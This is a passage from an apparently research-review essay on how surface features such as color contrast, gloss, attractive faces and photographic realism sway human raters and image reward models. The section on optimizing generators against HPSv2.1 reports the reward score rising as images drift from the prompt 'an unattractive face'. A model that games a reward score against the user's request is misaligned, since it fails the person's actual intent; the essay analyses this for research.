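The step from 30 to 45 percent added less than the step from 15 to 30, which might mean participants were approaching the peak of an inverted U. But different people judged each level, and the software toned down colors that a screen can't display, which would weaken the largest changes most. Laeng and colleagues didn't test anything above 45 percent, but they suspect that stronger contrast would start to look unnatural and might put people off.

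The procedure for raising contrast also made nearly every color in the painting more saturated, because the team stretched the range of saturation values for each hue upward from its minimum. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether people wanted colors that differed more from each other or just stronger colors. This may not matter much to a developer worried about oversaturated pictures, since either preference would favor the more vivid image.

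Participants could be influenced by a change without noticing it. Twenty-eight of them also viewed two versions of an image for five seconds and said whether the versions were identical. They noticed a 15 percent change in only about a third of trials, but usually noticed larger changes. Raters asked why they chose an image might therefore not mention its colors, even if the colors influenced them.

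Laeng and colleagues repeated the 15 percent comparison in a laboratory with 30 psychology students and a calibrated screen. The students looked at each pair for ten seconds before choosing. They picked the enhanced version over the original in 819 of 1,277 choices (64 percent), and the original over the reduced version in 855 of 1,305 (66 percent). An eye tracker showed that they looked at the higher-contrast image more often and for longer, and that their pupils were larger while they looked at it.

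### Whether forced choices reveal taste

The eye movements could mean that the students looked longer at the image they liked, or that they chose an image because it had drawn their attention. Laeng and colleagues take the second explanation seriously because of another experiment in the same paper.

Earlier researchers had rotated the hues of paintings on the color plane while keeping lightness the same. Viewers usually chose the original over the rotated versions, which seemed to show that they shared the artist's sense of color. Laeng and colleagues calculated that rotation also reduces color contrast, from an average of 1.22 for the originals in their set to averages between 1.00 and 1.10 for the rotated versions.

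They then showed 31 students each version alone for ten seconds and had them rate how much they liked it from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 4.42 and the three sets of rotated versions averaged 4.29, 4.38 and 4.60, with no statistically significant difference. The students' pupil responses didn't differ either. Two months later, 20 of the same students looked at all four versions of each painting together and marked their favorite. They picked the original nearly twice as often as any rotated version.

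Laeng and colleagues suggest that people who are indifferent between several images may choose whichever one stands out. A forced choice always produces a winner, even if the person likes all the options equally or dislikes them all. They compare this with an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Laeng and colleagues leave open whether people find color contrast beautiful in itself or it only attracts their attention.

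Reward model training treats both kinds of choice alike. From the 64 percent in the laboratory, a Bradley–Terry model would learn a score gap of about 0.58 in favor of the enhanced paintings, even if every student had been indifferent. A tie option, like the one in Pick-a-Pic, would help only if raters noticed they were indifferent and used it.

A common objection is that choices reveal small preferences that ratings miss. Someone who likes one painting slightly more than another may give both a 4 but still choose the same one every time. Laeng and colleagues reply that their participants used much of the scale, and that ratings in an earlier study did reveal differences between rotated and original paintings. In that study, by Altmann, Brachmann and Redies, 20 people rated the rotated versions lower. But its six-point scale had no neutral option, so participants had to lean one way or the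 other on every image.

A more important gap is that the students rated only hue-rotated paintings one at a time. Nobody rated the versions with deliberately raised or lowered contrast that way. The experiment shows that ratings and choices can disagree, but not that people were indifferent to contrast.

The experiments on photographs make complete indifference less likely as a general explanation. De Ridder and colleagues' subjects rated images on scales instead of choosing between them, and they still gave higher quality ratings to photographs with some extra color. Those experiments had few subjects and used natural scenes, which people may find easier to judge than abstract art. Still, people's taste for color seems real, though forced choices may exaggerate it.

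### Color edits against expert retouching

In *AesDistill*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared how much color experts and generative models choose when they retouch photographs. They took photographs from two collections that professionals had already retouched and had four image-editing models improve the colors and tones while keeping the content. They then trained a much smaller model, the student, to imitate the color changes. The student can recolor pixels but can't move or add anything.

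In the human study, twelve people compared versions of 64 photographs. They saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, without the names of the methods, and had to choose the one with the more appealing colors and tones, with no option for a tie. Three people judged each pair, for a total of 768 choices.

| Comparison | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev over expert | 47 of 48 | 98% |
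| FireRed-Image-Edit over expert | 44 of 48 | 92% |
| HunyuanImage over expert | 41 of 48 | 85% |
| Step1X-Edit over expert | 35 of 48 | 73% |
| All four generative models over expert | 167 of 192 | 87% |
| Student over expert | 135 of 192 | 70% |

The 87 percent for the generative models is hard to attribute to color. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that these models sometimes also changed the scene, by removing smoke, adding a boat or replacing the background of a portrait. The models probably changed sharpness or fine detail too. On LIQE, an automatic measure of technical image quality, FLUX.2-dev's images averaged 4.61, while the experts' images averaged about 2.9. Participants were supposed to judge only colors and tones, but they may not have been able to ignore the other changes.

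The student's 70 percent is better evidence about color because its edits leave the scene intact. Its LIQE score was 2.88, about the same as the experts'. The student did better on the general photographs (75 of 96) than on the portraits (60 of 96), perhaps because people are less tolerant of strong color on skin. But it also brightened dark areas, and the researchers did not measure how saturated the competing versions were. One of the models it imitated, Step1X-Edit, used fairly muted colors. These twelve people often preferred a learned color edit to a professional's, but the results don't show that saturation was the reason.

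*PREEN* (Ahn, 2026) tested stronger color more directly. PREEN predicts photo editor settings to give a photograph the look of a reference picture. Its "Vivid" mode strengthens the edit's color changes and leaves the brightness and contrast settings alone. Each color setting P, which lies between −1 and 1, becomes αP / (1 + (α − 1)|P|), with α set to 5. Settings of ±0.1 therefore become about ±0.36.

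The Vivid version therefore exaggerates the original edit, which doesn't always mean adding saturation. If the edit warms a photograph, the Vivid version is warmer still, and if the edit desaturates the greens, Vivid desaturates them further. Ahn reports that the pictures generally became more saturated as α rose, and that hues shifted only slightly. This isolates saturation less cleanly than multiplying chroma by a constant would, but both versions come from the same photograph and the same predicted edit.

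Ahn recruited 150 people online for three studies, 50 in each. In one study, participants saw the Vivid and default versions next to the reference picture and chose which matched its style better and which looked more beautiful on its own. Vivid won 73.4 percent of the 252 valid choices on style but only 42.5 percent on beauty. The 95 percent confidence interval for beauty, 35.6 to 49.4 percent, lies just below an even split.

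Vivid lost on beauty even though participants had to choose between images side by side, the conditions that worried Laeng and colleagues. Striking color evidently doesn't attract votes automatically and can lose when people consider it excessive, though participants may also have disliked the stronger color casts.

The results of *AesDistill* and *PREEN* are compatible because the two studies start from different points. A learned color edit can beat a cautious professional edit, while an already edited photograph can become less attractive when it is made more vivid. Both results would follow if attractiveness rises and then falls as color gets stronger, with the professional edits short of the peak and Vivid past it. But neither study varied color in enough steps to trace this curve, and the edits in both studies changed more than saturation.

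### From clean pictures to flawed ones

Because of the inverted U, human judgment can expose gross oversaturation. It is less useful against moderate excess, which people may actually enjoy.

These experiments don't show whether people would also overlook a malformed hand in a colorful picture. Because they change only color, the difference in quality in the weighted-choice model stays at zero. They can therefore measure how strongly color affects raters' choices, but not how much quality raters would give up for color.

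In a rough calculation, a modest increase in color contrast would hide mild faults in the ratings but not serious ones. The calculation assumes that color affects choices between generated pictures as strongly as it did in the laboratory study of paintings, and that its effect simply adds to that of the fault. If people chose the sound picture over the flawed one 64 percent of the time, raising the flawed picture's color contrast by 15 percent would make the two equally popular. If they chose the sound picture 90 percent of the time, the same increase would raise the flawed picture's share only from 10 to about 17 percent.

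The two effects may not add up, though. Strong color elsewhere in a picture could draw attention away from the bad hand, so raters penalize it less. But the eye-tracking results suggest the opposite, since viewers looked longer at the higher-contrast picture and would have had more opportunity to notice a fault. An experimenter could test this by adding the same color boost to an undamaged picture and a damaged copy, then comparing how many votes the boost gained each version.

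## Experiments on gloss, lighting, detail and attractive subjects

Mannering and colleagues came closer than the color experiments to testing whether a pleasing feature can outweigh image quality. They had people rank a mix of photographed and generated faces. The pleasing feature was the attractiveness of the person pictured. Raters notice attractiveness as quickly as a surface feature, though it isn't one, because changing it means changing the face. It is also poor evidence that a generator can draw hands or follow a prompt.

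### Ranking faces by quality

Forty-seven paid participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed a generator had made all the faces, but half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". They then scored each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

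The main test leaves out the generated faces and compares only the two photographs in each set, which should be about equal in fidelity because both came from a camera. If a participant ranks one photograph above the other and later scores their attractiveness at 70 and 55 respectively, the difference is +15 points. If attractiveness had nothing to do with the ranking, such differences would average about zero. Mannering and colleagues averaged them for each participant, then tested whether the participants' averages tended to be above zero.

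The averages did so under both wordings (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), and the difference was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants tended to rank trustworthy-looking faces higher too, though the evidence is weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

The fidelity result matters more for the question of gaming. If two photographs are equally good and a rater asked about quality prefers the one with the more attractive person, the rater seems to have mistaken the person's looks for the quality of the picture. This is similar to the attractiveness halo effect, long known to psychologists, in which people credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues such as intelligence. Makowski and colleagues had already found something like it in judgments of realism. They briefly showed people real faces and asked which ones were computer-generated,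 and people more often judged the attractive faces to be real.

The ranking result has other possible explanations. The same people ranked the photographs and then scored the faces for attractiveness. A participant who ranked a photograph first because it was sharp might then have given the face a higher score, perhaps just to be consistent. The experiment also assumes that the photographs are of equal fidelity. CelebA-HQ labels none of them as blurry, but portraits differ in light, focus and background, and good studio light makes both the picture and the face look better. A cleaner experiment would take the attractiveness scores from other people and compare two versions of one photograph that differ only in the face.

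The sample was also small. The 47 participants were split across five versions of the survey, so only about nine people saw each face. Participants who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, as we would expect if looking carefully weakens it, but this relationship was not statistically significant.

### What the bias could do to a leaderboard

The p-values show that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the bias is. A simulated leaderboard gives a better idea. Mannering and colleagues treated photographs and generated faces as two competing teams and used the participants' rankings to decide each match. Both teams started with an Elo rating of 1500. After each match the winner took points from the loser, 32 if their ratings were equal and fewer if the winner was already ahead. If one team leads by D points, its expected share of wins is

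1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

One pairing matched the more attractive generated face from each set against the less attractive photograph, and the other matched the less attractive generated face against the more attractive photograph. The table gives the average result of 10,000 simulations and the win rates calculated from the formula.

| Pairing | Wording | Lead of the generated faces | Their expected win rate |
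|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces more attractive | Fidelity | 117 | 66% |
| | Aesthetic | 131 | 68% |
| | Both | 124 | 67% |
| Photographs more attractive | Fidelity | 3 | 50% |
| | Aesthetic | −24 | 47% |
| | Both | −12 | 48% |

The attractiveness gap was much larger in one pairing than in the other, which may be why attractiveness seemed to help the generated faces far more than the photographs. In the first pairing, the generated faces were 33.8 points more attractive on the 100-point scale. In the second, the photographs were 9.8 points more attractive. Averaged over both pairings, attractiveness was about 61 for the generated faces and 49 for the photographs, which put the photographs at a 12-point disadvantage.

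We can roughly correct for this by drawing a straight line through the two combined results. Each extra point of attractiveness then adds about 3 Elo points, and generated faces would lead by about 19 points if both teams were equally attractive. The photographs therefore gained nothing from being real. Participants may have overlooked faults in the generated faces, or there may have been few to see, because CelebA-HQ faces are easy for a generator trained on that collection. The simulation shows that attractiveness can decide between pictures of similar quality, but it is weak evidence that raters would forgive an obvious defect in an attractive face.

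A real leaderboard would also dilute the effect, because many prompts don't ask for people. Suppose one comparison in five shows faces, where the generator with the prettier faces has the same advantage as in the first pairing, and the other four are even. That generator would then win about 53 percent of all comparisons, a lead of 24 Elo points instead of 124. This could still separate two adjacent generators on a leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability and do not claim to have measured a distortion in any existing ranking.

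### The same bias in reward models

The team then looked for the bias in reward models. They used editing software on 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive", by four random amounts, which produced 16,000 images. Each reward model scored all the images with the caption "a photo of a face", and the team calculated how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

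| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlate |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

When researchers used PickScore and HPSv2 to tune inpainting generators, the two models shifted color in opposite directions. However, PickScore and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, give higher scores to similar kinds of faces. CLIP, the starting point for several of these models, does not show the same pattern. Its scores correlated most strongly with heavy makeup, and that correlation was negative (−0.33). This difference suggests that the reward models acquired the bias from training on human choices.

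The editing software may have changed more than attractiveness, for example by making faces look younger or by producing cleaner images for some edits than for others. Mannering and colleagues therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, since its training data included real images. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, a modest association in which attractiveness accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in scores. When the team predicted the scores from all 40 attributes and gradually raised the penalty for using each one, attractiveness was the last to drop out, well after the attribute for wearing a hat.

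These results make it harder to use human judgment as the standard for judging reward models. If raters and reward models both give higher scores to images with attractive faces, a developer who compares the scores will find agreement and may conclude that the reward model is working properly.

ImageReward is the exception. Its correlation with attractiveness was the lowest of the five, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each image. Mannering and colleagues note that ImageReward's raters received instructions that stressed fidelity and graded each image before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. This fits the finding that the fidelity wording reduced the bias. But even ImageReward's strongest correlation, with narrow eyes, was weak compared with those of HPSv2.1 and PickScore, so the model may instead be less sensitive to faces in general.

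### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

A reward model's bias toward attractive faces can also work against the user's request. Mannering and colleagues gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and raised the images' HPSv2.1 scores with ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise from which an image starts. A separate model rated the attractiveness of the images from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the average rating had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward agreement with the prompt, but its score rose as the images matched the prompt less.

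In a smaller run with 300 images, a classifier judged that 61 faces had changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. Most faces whose apparent age changed became younger. Training the generators themselves on reward scores also made faces more attractive, but it removed some visible defects too, so part of the gain in score probably reflected a real improvement in the images.

Nobody showed the optimized faces to raters, so we don't know whether people who had read the prompt would have shared the reward model's preference for the attractive version.

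The team also tried to remove the bias from the scores. If S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

S + β₀A + β₁

For example, if β₀ were −2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 1.8 points and one with 0.4 would lose 0.8, so the first face's lead would shrink by one point. The other constant, β₁, shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The procedure chooses both constants to change the scores as little as possible while reducing mutual information, a measure of how much one can learn about a face's score from its attractiveness.

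The correction cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 0.33 to 0.09. No correlation above 0.11 remained across four reward models and five generators. But a low correlation doesn't prove that the scores are better. Distortion usually makes a face less attractive, so a correction that ignores why a face is unattractive may remove some of the penalty for distortion. Mannering and colleagues did not check whether careful raters agreed more with the corrected scores. The correction also leaves the human choices as biased as before.

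### How attractive generated faces are

A bias toward attractive faces matters more if generators differ in how attractive they make people. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 adults in the United States rated the attractiveness of generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The prompts for the generated faces asked for people such as a doctor or a cook and never mentioned looks. The 614 photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5).

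The generators' average attractiveness ratings therefore differ by as much as 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. If raters tend to prefer images of attractive people, such differences could affect a comparison between generators even when nobody asks for beauty. But the raters in this study judged only attractiveness, using oval cutouts that hid hair, clothing and background. They did not say which image was better, so the study shows an opportunity for bias but does not show that it changed anyone's ranking.

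The photographs came from research collections, and their poses and lighting may explain some of the gap. We also can't tell from the study how much preference tuning contributed. Faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022 before Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 existed, already scored well above the photographs on software measures of attractiveness. Training data may therefore account for much of the gap.

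Human ratings and automated measures differed for several recent generators. Faces from Grok Image, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro scored no higher than photographs on the average of three automated measures, but people rated them 0.37 to 0.62 points higher. Across successive versions of Midjourney, the generated faces' advantage over photographs shrank on the automated measures but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings. Alvero and colleagues suggest that measures trained on photographs may miss what people find appealing in newer generated faces.

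A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing surface features. Participants judged job applicants whose profiles showed ordinary photographs, retouched versions of them, or very attractive generated faces. The retouching smoothed the skin and brightened the picture but did not change the shape of the face. Applicants with retouched photographs did no better than those with the originals, with average hireability ratings of 5.46 and 5.42 out of 7. Those with generated faces averaged 5.53, a small but statistically significant advantage over the originals.

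Smooth skin and brightness were evidently not enough to impress these participants. But the retouching was mild, nobody rated how attractive it made the faces, and people judging a job applicant have more to consider than the picture.

Seeing the generated faces also made participants less likely to recommend real applicants for an interview. They recommended 72.5 percent of applicants, compared with 77.4 percent among participants who had judged the same applicants after seeing ordinary photographs. If image raters react similarly, their rating of a plain portrait may depend on how many polished ones they have just seen.

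### Food pictures that look more appetizing

In *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, Califano and Spence (2024) found a similar preference for generated pictures of food. They collected 15 food photographs and had ChatGPT describe each one, then make a new picture from the description with the image generator DALL-E 3. In the main experiment, 297 people saw the pictures one at a time and rated how appetizing the food looked on a nine-point scale.

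People who were told nothing about the pictures rated the generated versions about a third of a point higher. They never compared two versions side by side, so forced choice can't explain this advantage. In a second group, which saw correct labels, the overall advantage disappeared, and people found ultra-processed foods such as fries and milkshakes more appetizing in the real photographs. A third group saw reversed labels, believed the generated pictures were real, and rated them even higher.

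The University of Oxford press release *AI-generated food images look tastier than real ones* attributes the preference to features such as symmetry, shape, gloss, lighting and color. Califano and Spence are more cautious in the paper itself. They noticed that some of the generated food looked glossier and that its lighting was warmer and more uniform, and they connected this with earlier research on what makes food look appealing. However, they did not manipulate or measure these features, and they recommend image analysis as a next step.

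The generated pictures also differed in content. One showed more fries than the original photograph, and the press release mentions extra whipped cream. Hungry people might well prefer a larger portion under any lighting. The experiment therefore shows that people can prefer generated pictures to photographs, but not how much of that preference is due to gloss or light.

The effect of the labels is more informative. The same pictures gained or lost appeal depending on what people believed about their origin. People withdrew their preference after seeing the labels, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the unlabeled ratings were gamed, because the labels revealed no flaw in the pictures. The labels probably mattered because people want to eat real food, and the same labels might matter less to someone choosing an illustration.

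### Gloss as the only difference

Meert, Pandelaere and Patrick (2013), in *Taking a shine to it*, tested gloss more directly. They gave 36 adults four dance leaflets that other people had judged equally attractive. Two were on glossy paper and two on ordinary paper, and which two were glossy varied. When participants ranked the leaflets from best to worst, the average rank was 1.81 for the glossy ones and 3.21 for the others. We calculate from these averages that participants ranked a glossy leaflet above a non-glossy one about 85 percent of the time. Among 34 children aged four and five, who ranked pictures of Santa Claus, the figure was about 62 percent.

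This effect is larger than any in the experiments on color contrast, but it may not be due to gloss alone. Silvia, Rodriguez and colleagues note in *Aesthetic Preference for Glossy Materials* (2021) that glossy photo paper can reproduce colors and fine detail better than ordinary paper. People who rank both kinds of paper together can also easily see that the difference between them is gloss.

Silvia and colleagues avoided both problems. They printed four landscape photographs on the same glossy paper and sprayed half of the prints with a clear matte finish. Each of their 100 participants saw only glossy prints or only matte prints, and could handle them for as long as they liked.

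| Question, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Glossy prints | Matte prints |
|---|---|---|
| How attractive is the photograph? | 5.04 | 4.81 |
| How colorful is it? | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| What is its overall quality? | 5.20 | 5.42 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The participants may have found the glossy prints slightly more attractive, but they didn't rate them higher for quality, which we would expect if people mistook gloss for quality. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, though. Its 95 percent confidence interval for attractiveness runs from a small preference for matte (0.16 standard deviations) to a fairly strong preference for gloss (0.62).

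Participants who scored low on a measure of interest in art and beauty clearly preferred the glossy prints, while those who scored high liked both kinds equally. Silvia and colleagues tested nine such traits and found a significant effect for only this one, so they treat the result as tentative. If it holds up, the choice of raters would affect how strongly ratings favor gloss.

Both experiments concern the surface of the paper, whereas people who complain that a generated picture is glossy usually mean that the things in it look wet, polished or plastic. Marketing research on glossy objects comes somewhat closer to that meaning. The American Marketing Association's *Consumers Prefer Gloss over Matte* reports that people bid more for a glossy display tray than for a matte one, and that shoppers on a secondhand marketplace tended to click more often on a glossy bag. Donaldson (2025), in *Ooh,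 shiny! Why we like to buy glossy products*, reports that consumers would pay 72 percent more for glossy products, and explains that they associate gloss with newness.

Online shoppers choose from pictures, but they are choosing a bag to own, so someone who clicks on a shiny bag may want one that looks new and have no opinion about the photograph. Gloss can also give a bad impression. *Visual Design Cues Impacting Food Choice*, a review, reports that glossy food looks fresher, but that people expect food in glossy packages to be less tasty and less healthy. A generator that makes everything shiny would therefore probably help some pictures and hurt others.

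### Contrast, sharpness and light

Photographers often increase the contrast between light and dark to make a picture more striking. Ueda, Spence and Okajima (2020), in *Effects of varying the standard deviation of the luminance*, tested contrast on its own. Thirteen students looked at real pieces of cake through a headset with a camera. Software multiplied the spread of brightness across the cake by 0.5, 2 or 3 without changing its colors or average brightness.

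As contrast increased, the cake looked drier and less delicious to the students. It even tasted drier and worse to them, although the cake itself hadn't changed. More contrast evidently doesn't improve every picture, and here it may have made the cake look crumbly. But the students never saw the cake with its original contrast, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a slight increase would have made it more appealing.

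There is less evidence on sharpness. In *Vagueness and volume*, people compared painted faces with sharp or blurred contours and judged which had more depth. They tended to choose the sharp version, which got more than 70 percent of the choices for one painting. This shows that sharpness can change how people perceive a picture, but not that they like the sharper picture more or think it is better made.

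Evidence on brightness has a similar gap. In *Factors impacting human-perceived visual quality on television displays*, viewers preferred the brighter version of a television's movie mode. That setting brightens the whole screen, whereas dramatic lighting depends on where the light in a scene comes from and what it leaves in shadow. Califano and Spence's impression that the generated food was more evenly lit is, if anything, evidence against a general preference for dramatic lighting.

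A brief search found no experiment that varied sharpness, fine detail or dramatic lighting on its own and recorded which version people preferred. Such experiments may exist, especially in research on photography and displays. If raters preferred a crowded picture to a plain one, the reason could be its fine texture or just that there is more to look at.

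## What recorded choices between generated images show

Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 and similar datasets record choices made in ordinary rating work, which makes them more realistic than an experiment with altered photographs. But two images for the same prompt can differ in color, sharpness, anatomy and subject at once, so researchers have to infer afterward what the raters rewarded.

### Estimating what raters reward

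The usual method is to measure the same attributes in both images of each pair, subtract one image's measurements from the other's, and use logistic regression to predict the choice from the differences. This is the weighted-choice model with weights estimated from recorded choices. If an attribute has a weight of 0.5, one extra unit of it multiplies the odds of being chosen by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, when the images are otherwise equal.

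In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wrote 61 yes-or-no questions about an image's composition, quality, fidelity and other properties. Trained annotators answered them for 48,000 images, a third each from ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, and the researchers trained a vision-language model to give the same answers. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, so two images differ by 1, 0 or −1 on each question. The researchers then fitted a weight for each question to 44,000 human choices from HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB.

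The weighted checklist matched 81.7 percent of human choices on the HPD v2 test set, compared with 83.3 percent for HPSv2. Attributes that people can name therefore predict these choices almost as well as a reward model whose scores nobody can explain.

Xu, Huang and colleagues also used the checklist to compare the chosen and rejected images in 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They report that the choices were biased on several of the checklist's 18 groups of questions. Some differences between chosen and rejected images are desirable. We would want raters to choose images with better anatomy, for example. A difference would be a fault in the raters if they favored an attribute that shouldn't matter, or gave one attribute so much weight that they overlooked something more important.

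### Why the weights can mislead

In this made-up example, raters care about correct hands but not vivid color. The newer of two generators makes pictures that are more vivid and more correct.

| Type of pair | Pairs | More vivid image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Newer generator against older one; the vivid image also has better hands | 100 | 90 |
| Same generator; hands equally good | 100 | 50 |
| All pairs | 200 | 140 |

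The more vivid image wins 70 percent of the time overall. A regression on vividness alone gives it a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, even though the raters ignored vividness. Adding correctness to the regression reduces the weight on vividness to zero and gives correctness a weight of 2.2.

This correction works only if the researcher can measure correctness well. Suppose a software checker detects the difference in hands in only half of the first 100 pairs. The regression then gives vividness a weight of 0.55, because vividness still helps to predict the choices in the pairs the checker missed. In practice, software can calculate saturation exactly from the pixels but often misses a malformed hand, so a regression will tend to attribute some of the effect of correctness to color.

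Attributes the researcher leaves out cause the same problem. If the newer generator also produces better-looking people, the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found could be mistaken for a preference for vivid color.

This kind of confusion can arise in the real datasets. Wu and colleagues built each pair in HPD v2 from two different generators. HPDv3, the dataset behind *HPSv3*, adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, along with high-quality photographs. The photographs could mislead in the opposite direction, because a photograph usually has correct hands and may have plainer colors than a generated picture. Raters who choose it for the hands would then appear to prefer plainer colors.

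Comparing only images from the same generator would remove some of the confusion, though two such images can still differ in correctness. The user study in *CSFlow* (2026) was stricter. It paired images that two versions of a generator had made from the same prompt and random seed, so their content was roughly the same. Participants first marked each image as correct or incorrect, and were told that unnatural texture or shifted color didn't make an image incorrect. Only pairs with two correct images went on to the second stage, in which 49 people made 393 choices. Correctness therefore can't explain much of those choices. But because the study excluded every pair with an incorrect image, it also can't show how many errors raters would accept in exchange for a better look.

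How researchers define an attribute also matters. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) relates ratings of 347 photographs to seven features, which annotators scored higher when they judged them more favorably. One feature combines colorfulness, color harmony and vivid color. A photograph with pleasant, muted colors might score well on it. A positive weight would then show that people like good color, which is almost true by definition, but not that they like strong color.

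### Color, brightness and sharpness in the records

Directly estimating how surface features affect raters' choices would require measuring saturation, brightness and detail from the pixels and controlling for correctness. A short search found no such estimate for Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2, HPDv3 or leaderboard votes, although one may exist. The checklist in *VisionReward* comes closest, but it records judgments about images rather than pixel measurements.

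*MR-IQA-2* (2026) measures surface features in six datasets where people rated the quality of single images. Average ratings generally rose with sharpness in all six. For brightness, contrast, saturation and colorfulness, the relation was weaker, curved or inconsistent across datasets.

This result is some evidence against a general taste for saturated images. But raters judged images one at a time, so it doesn't show whether they would choose the more saturated image in a side-by-side comparison. We would expect a curved relation from the color experiments, in which ratings rose to a peak and then fell. Sharpness is also only partly a surface feature. Blur hides what is in a picture, so a rater may be right to mark down a blurry image.

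### What goes with a favorable verdict

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to each compare about 30 pairs of images from open generators. The researchers rated each pair overall and on six attributes, using a five-point scale from the first image being much better to the second being much better. They could also mark an attribute as not relevant.

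| Attribute | What raters compared |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Which image looks better |
| Artifacts | Stray sparkles or unfinished areas, but not deformed objects |
| Anatomy | Shapes of bodies and objects, including missing parts |
| Composition | Whether the location and number of things match the prompt |
| Object adherence | Whether the objects in the prompt are present |
| Style | Details of style and color |

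The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object adherence may matter relatively little to people. If so, raters would often accept a good-looking picture that left out something the user asked for.

A less worrying explanation is that both images in most pairs may have contained the requested objects, so raters could seldom choose between them on that basis, however much they cared about it. To test this, we would need to look only at pairs in which one image lacks a requested object.

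We can't infer from the strong correlations how much each attribute counts either, because the attributes are correlated with each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that the overall verdict correlates at 0.8 with aesthetics and 0.5 with anatomy, and that the two attributes correlate at 0.6 with each other. A regression on both would give aesthetics a standardized weight of 0.78 and anatomy only 0.03. Anatomy could therefore correlate with a favorable verdict while adding almost nothing to it.

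Raters may also have decided whether they liked an image before judging its details, and given it better marks for anatomy without checking the hands. This halo effect would matter a lot for gaming, because an attractive surface could then raise the marks for correctness. The study can't distinguish this effect from the simpler possibility that better generators do better on everything.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also gave the questions to multimodal language models, which take both text and images. For GPT-4o, aesthetics was still related to the overall verdict, but the six attributes were barely related to one another. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, object adherence was strongly related to the overall verdict, which was not the case for people. The researchers conclude that the models reach verdicts similar to people's, but in a different way.

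The difference may be partly due to how the questions were presented. People saw all the questions on one screen, under the two images. The models were prompted about one attribute at a time, so a model's answer about color had less chance to affect its answer about anatomy. This might explain why GPT-4o's answers were more separate, and people might also answer more independently if they saw each question alone.

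The models' overall verdicts did not match the human ones very closely. Across the dataset, PickScore correlated with the human verdict at 0.50, GPT-4o at 0.46, and HPSv2 and ImageReward both at 0.40. Even PickScore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in human verdicts, though some of the rest must come from differences between raters.

In a separate set of tests, the researchers built the correct answer into the images. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body and gave half of the renderings impossible joint positions.

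| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically correct? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| Are the objects in the stated direction? | 99% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Does the image have the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

Guessing would get about half of the anatomy questions right, so these models could barely judge anatomy, though newer models may be better. People who were asked directly about anatomy, with only one body to look at, were still wrong about one time in five. A rater who is asked only which picture they prefer has less reason to check the anatomy, though the faults in generated pictures may sometimes be more obvious than a bent joint.

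### Choosing realism over the prompt

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, compared human choices with those of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. They wanted to tune a generator on 5,000 pairs from a filtered selection of Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, using human labels for only a quarter of them. On a held-out sample, Qwen agreed with the human label on just over 80 percent of pairs, while CLIP agreed on about 50 percent, no better than chance.

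The team then looked at pairs where Qwen and the human rater chose different images. They say Qwen's choices followed the requested content and artistic style more strictly, but that it often failed to connect words such as "8k" with realistic texture. They also say people strongly favored images that looked like photographs, and frequently overlooked missing details or a request for a painting if an image looked realistic.

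If this is right, raters give up correctness for appearance, which the experiments on color couldn't test. But the evidence is thin, because Pham and colleagues illustrate the claim with four prompts and don't report how many pairs they examined or how often each pattern occurred. At a disagreement rate of 20 percent, the 5,000 pairs would contain about 1,000 disagreements.

Looking only at disagreements can also exaggerate the pattern, because it leaves out any pair in which Qwen and the human both rejected a realistic image that lacked a detail. The prompts are ambiguous too. One of the four asks for a realistic photo, and another asks for a painting that is also "realistic" and "cinematic". Someone who chose the more photographic image in these cases may have been following the prompt.

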